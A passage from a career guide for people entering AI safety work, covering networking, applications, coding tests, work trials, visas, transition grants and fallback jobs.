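Reproducing or checking existing research is often a better first project than starting something new. Other BlueDot participants reproduced a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI that tested whether models try to persuade people on harmful topics, and audited a benchmark for moral sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear about right and wrong). The original researchers are also an obvious audience for such a project.

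### Getting to know people

Meeting people before finishing a project is useful because they can say whether anyone needs it. Barnes's respondents recommended going to events, particularly in Washington. Six ARENA participants were in hiring processes when the course ended, and two of them had got there directly through spending five weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety organisations share. Many participants learned most about the field over lunch and dinner.

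People who live near such an office can email its operations staff, describe their project and ask to visit for a day. Those who live far away can write to researchers, preferably with a specific question, because "I'd love to pick your brain" gives a researcher nothing to answer. For example, the sender could explain that they reran the researcher's test on two newer models and the effect vanished in one of them, then ask whether the wording of the prompts could be the reason. Many researchers still won't reply, usually because they are busy.

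To get a useful reference, a newcomer usually has to work with someone, not just talk to them. After a good conversation, the newcomer could offer to do a specific ten-hour task by a certain date. If the task is unpaid, it should stay small. Marais, the web designer who spent six months trying to enter the field, has heard rumours of people taking advantage of newcomers who believe in the cause and need experience. If a second unpaid project for the same organisation comes up, that is a good time to ask about a contract.

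### Applications

People who screen applications spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each CV, according to estimates in *New talent is coming to AI safety*. Anthropic advises applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CV, where a screener will see it even in 30 seconds.

Using AI to match a CV to the advert can backfire. Recruiters in the same interviews described CVs that fitted the job too perfectly to be genuine, and one had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks applicants to use AI to refine their ideas rather than replace them. Anthropic uses Claude to write job descriptions and develop interview questions, but not to decide whom to hire.

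Employers often underestimate how long their application forms take. One applicant found several essay questions on a form that was supposed to take half an hour. Fellowship applications get quicker after the first one. Most programmes ask similar questions, according to yeedrag, who reused polished answers from the MATS form.

Spreading applications across jobs of different difficulty also helps. One reasonable split is a quarter ambitious choices, half jobs that fit well, and a quarter jobs outside AI safety that build the same skills.

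### Interviews, coding tests and work trials

METR's published hiring stages are a coding test, one or more take-home work tests, technical interviews, behavioural interviews about how the person works, and an in-person work trial. Not every candidate goes through all of them.

Anthropic interviews people by video. Technical candidates write code live in a shared tool such as Colab or CodeSignal. They can look things up, but Anthropic warns that anyone who isn't comfortable with basic syntax and standard libraries will lose time. Interviews for non-technical jobs are conversations about how the candidate thinks through problems and why they want the work.

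Anthropic once barred candidates from using AI at any stage of its hiring process, but it relaxed the rule in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Candidates could then use Claude to polish an application, research the company and practise answers, but not in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic told them to. The company said it would keep revising the rules, so candidates should check them before each stage.

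Engineers who now leave most of their coding to agents therefore have to practise without them. A common target is to solve medium-difficulty interview problems in under 30 minutes. The CodeSignal test that MATS used for its winter 2026 fellowship also banned AI, and mostly required applicants to change and reorganise code they had already written. yeedrag recommends practice in writing code that is easy to change. yeedrag also reports that the average applicant scored about 540 out of 600, so a good score does little to distinguish an applicant, and another week of practice may help less than a better project.

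A work trial comes closest to the direct experience that employers trust most. Some employers told MATS Research that they would like trials of about four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship does. Such trials would help unknown candidates, but would use up most of a year's holiday for someone with a job. Before agreeing to a trial, a candidate should ask about pay, hours, remote work and when the employer will decide.

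One operations candidate excelled in a trial, despite a less relevant CV, by setting priorities, being thorough and using independent judgement. If the task is to repair a faulty evaluation in three days, for example, a candidate could spend the first morning identifying the fault that affects the result most and check that choice with the supervisor. They could then fix it by the second evening and hand over a list of the smaller faults that remain. Someone who tries to fix everything without consulting the supervisor may have nothing that works by the deadline.

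Work tests can be badly designed too. One measured a different skill from the main one in the job description. Failing such a test is weak evidence that the person couldn't do the job.

### Location and visas

Most of Anthropic's staff live in the San Francisco Bay Area and come to the office regularly, though some live further away and come in for one week a month. Anthropic sponsors visas and green cards for eligible roles. METR helps with relocation. It says it could "likely" sponsor an infrastructure engineer in Berkeley for an H-1B work visa that is exempt from the annual limit and so avoids the usual lottery (METR, 2026).

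Visa sponsorship can be harder to get for junior posts. In an older hiring round, METR could sponsor visas for every job it listed except research assistant. GovAI can sponsor visas for its three-month London fellowship, which gives people from other countries a chance to earn a reference in person. It makes sense to ask about sponsorship before starting a long work test.

People outside the US, the UK and the EU have fewer options. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected that most fellowships and jobs are in those places, and that the few open to everyone are for technical people. BlueDot's courses help somewhat because they run online across many time zones. ARENA's latest group included people from India and Argentina. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for months.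 Courses don't solve the visa problem, though, and nobody has found a solution for experienced non-technical people who can't move.

### Paying for the change

Several funders pay people to change careers. BlueDot Impact gives rapid grants of up to $20,000, which can cover time, living costs, computing and travel. It has awarded 1,362 of them, worth $4.3 million in total, so the average is only about $3,200. It usually decides on applications within five days.

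BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who will work full-time on changing careers. The 84 grants so far average about $63,000. Applicants must show that they have already started, for example with recent research, technical work or writing. The form takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's or a PhD, and it can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China.

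Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to people in any country and at any career stage, and covers degrees. It aims to decide within six weeks. One recipient, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft who took BlueDot's course, then used a grant to leave her job and do a master's in machine learning in London. After an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, she joined the UK AI Security Institute, where she now tests models for signs of misalignment. Her route took well over a year but didn't require a doctorate.

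Grants are far from certain. Only three of the 18 experienced professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* mentioned winning a transition grant or paid fellowship, and one successful career-changer found the grants hard to understand from the outside. The safest plan is to keep the current job until a grant, fellowship or contract arrives.

### Age and career stage

Those professionals averaged 15 years' experience, and many found that employers couldn't interpret it. Several people told a public health worker with over 20 years' experience, much of it in government, that former government employees were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety. She replied that public health staff constantly make decisions with too little information and money.

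It helps to describe past work in terms of the employer's problem. "Directed a regional immunisation programme" may mean nothing to a small nonprofit, so an applicant could instead write "Hired 14 people in ten weeks and opened six sites with incomplete data", which the nonprofit may need to do itself. Successif and High Impact Professionals advise experienced people on such career changes. Experienced security specialists have had a more direct option, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a seven-day BlueDot bootcamp for them in Las Vegas in 2026.

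Anthropic doesn't offer internships, so students have to look to fellowships, university groups and assistant posts for their first reference.

### Signs that a search is failing

Employers rarely explain rejections, and Anthropic gives no feedback on CVs or interviews. The best substitute for feedback is a record of how far each application got.

| What keeps happening | Likely reason | What to change |
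|---|---|---|
| No interviews | The CV shows no relevant work, or the person needs a visa the employer won't sponsor | Ask someone who hires people to read the CV; check sponsorship first; finish a project |
| Interviews, then failed tests | A gap in skill, or too little practice without AI | Stop applying for two months and practise, or try a different kind of job |
| Good tests, then rejection in the last round | A stronger candidate, or weak references | Keep applying; look for short contracts with people who could become referees |
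| Polite praise for a project, but no questions about it | The question doesn't matter to anyone | Let a researcher suggest the next one |
| Only unpaid work on offer | The organisation has no money, or no need for the skill | Set an end date and approach other employers |

An applicant can't conclude much from a few rejections. If one application in ten normally led to an interview, the chance of getting none from 20 applications would be 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. After 30 it would be about 4%, so bad luck would no longer be a good explanation.

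Some people respond by giving up on applications. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advises discouraged applicants to find something useful and do it without waiting for approval, if they can motivate themselves and have enough savings. Its writer had concentrated on applying for jobs and fellowships for about seven months in 2025 and grown discouraged. Five of the 18 experienced professionals had begun building something independently.

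People who work alone can produce excellent public work, but they rarely get a reference from it, and one interviewee worried that the field would end up with many disconnected projects. A reasonable compromise is to work on a problem that an existing organisation has and show its staff a first version within a month.

### Jobs that build the same skills

Someone whose savings are running out, or who has had no interviews after a year, should probably take a job outside AI safety. The best fallback job has daily tasks similar to those of the job they wanted, and a manager who will vouch for them.

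A research engineer could look for work testing machine learning systems or running the infrastructure they depend on. Someone interested in safeguards could work on stopping fraud or spam, and a future security specialist could investigate intrusions at a hospital or a bank. Barnes's respondents recommended startups for learning engineering and how to work quickly, and also for operations. Someone interested in policy would learn more about how officials make decisions by working in a legislator's office than by taking another course.

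Even these jobs have become harder for young people to get, especially in software. Someone who has one can keep up with AI safety in two or three hours a week and complete one small public project a year. Anthropic lets people reapply after 12 months, or sooner if their skills or experience have changed significantly.
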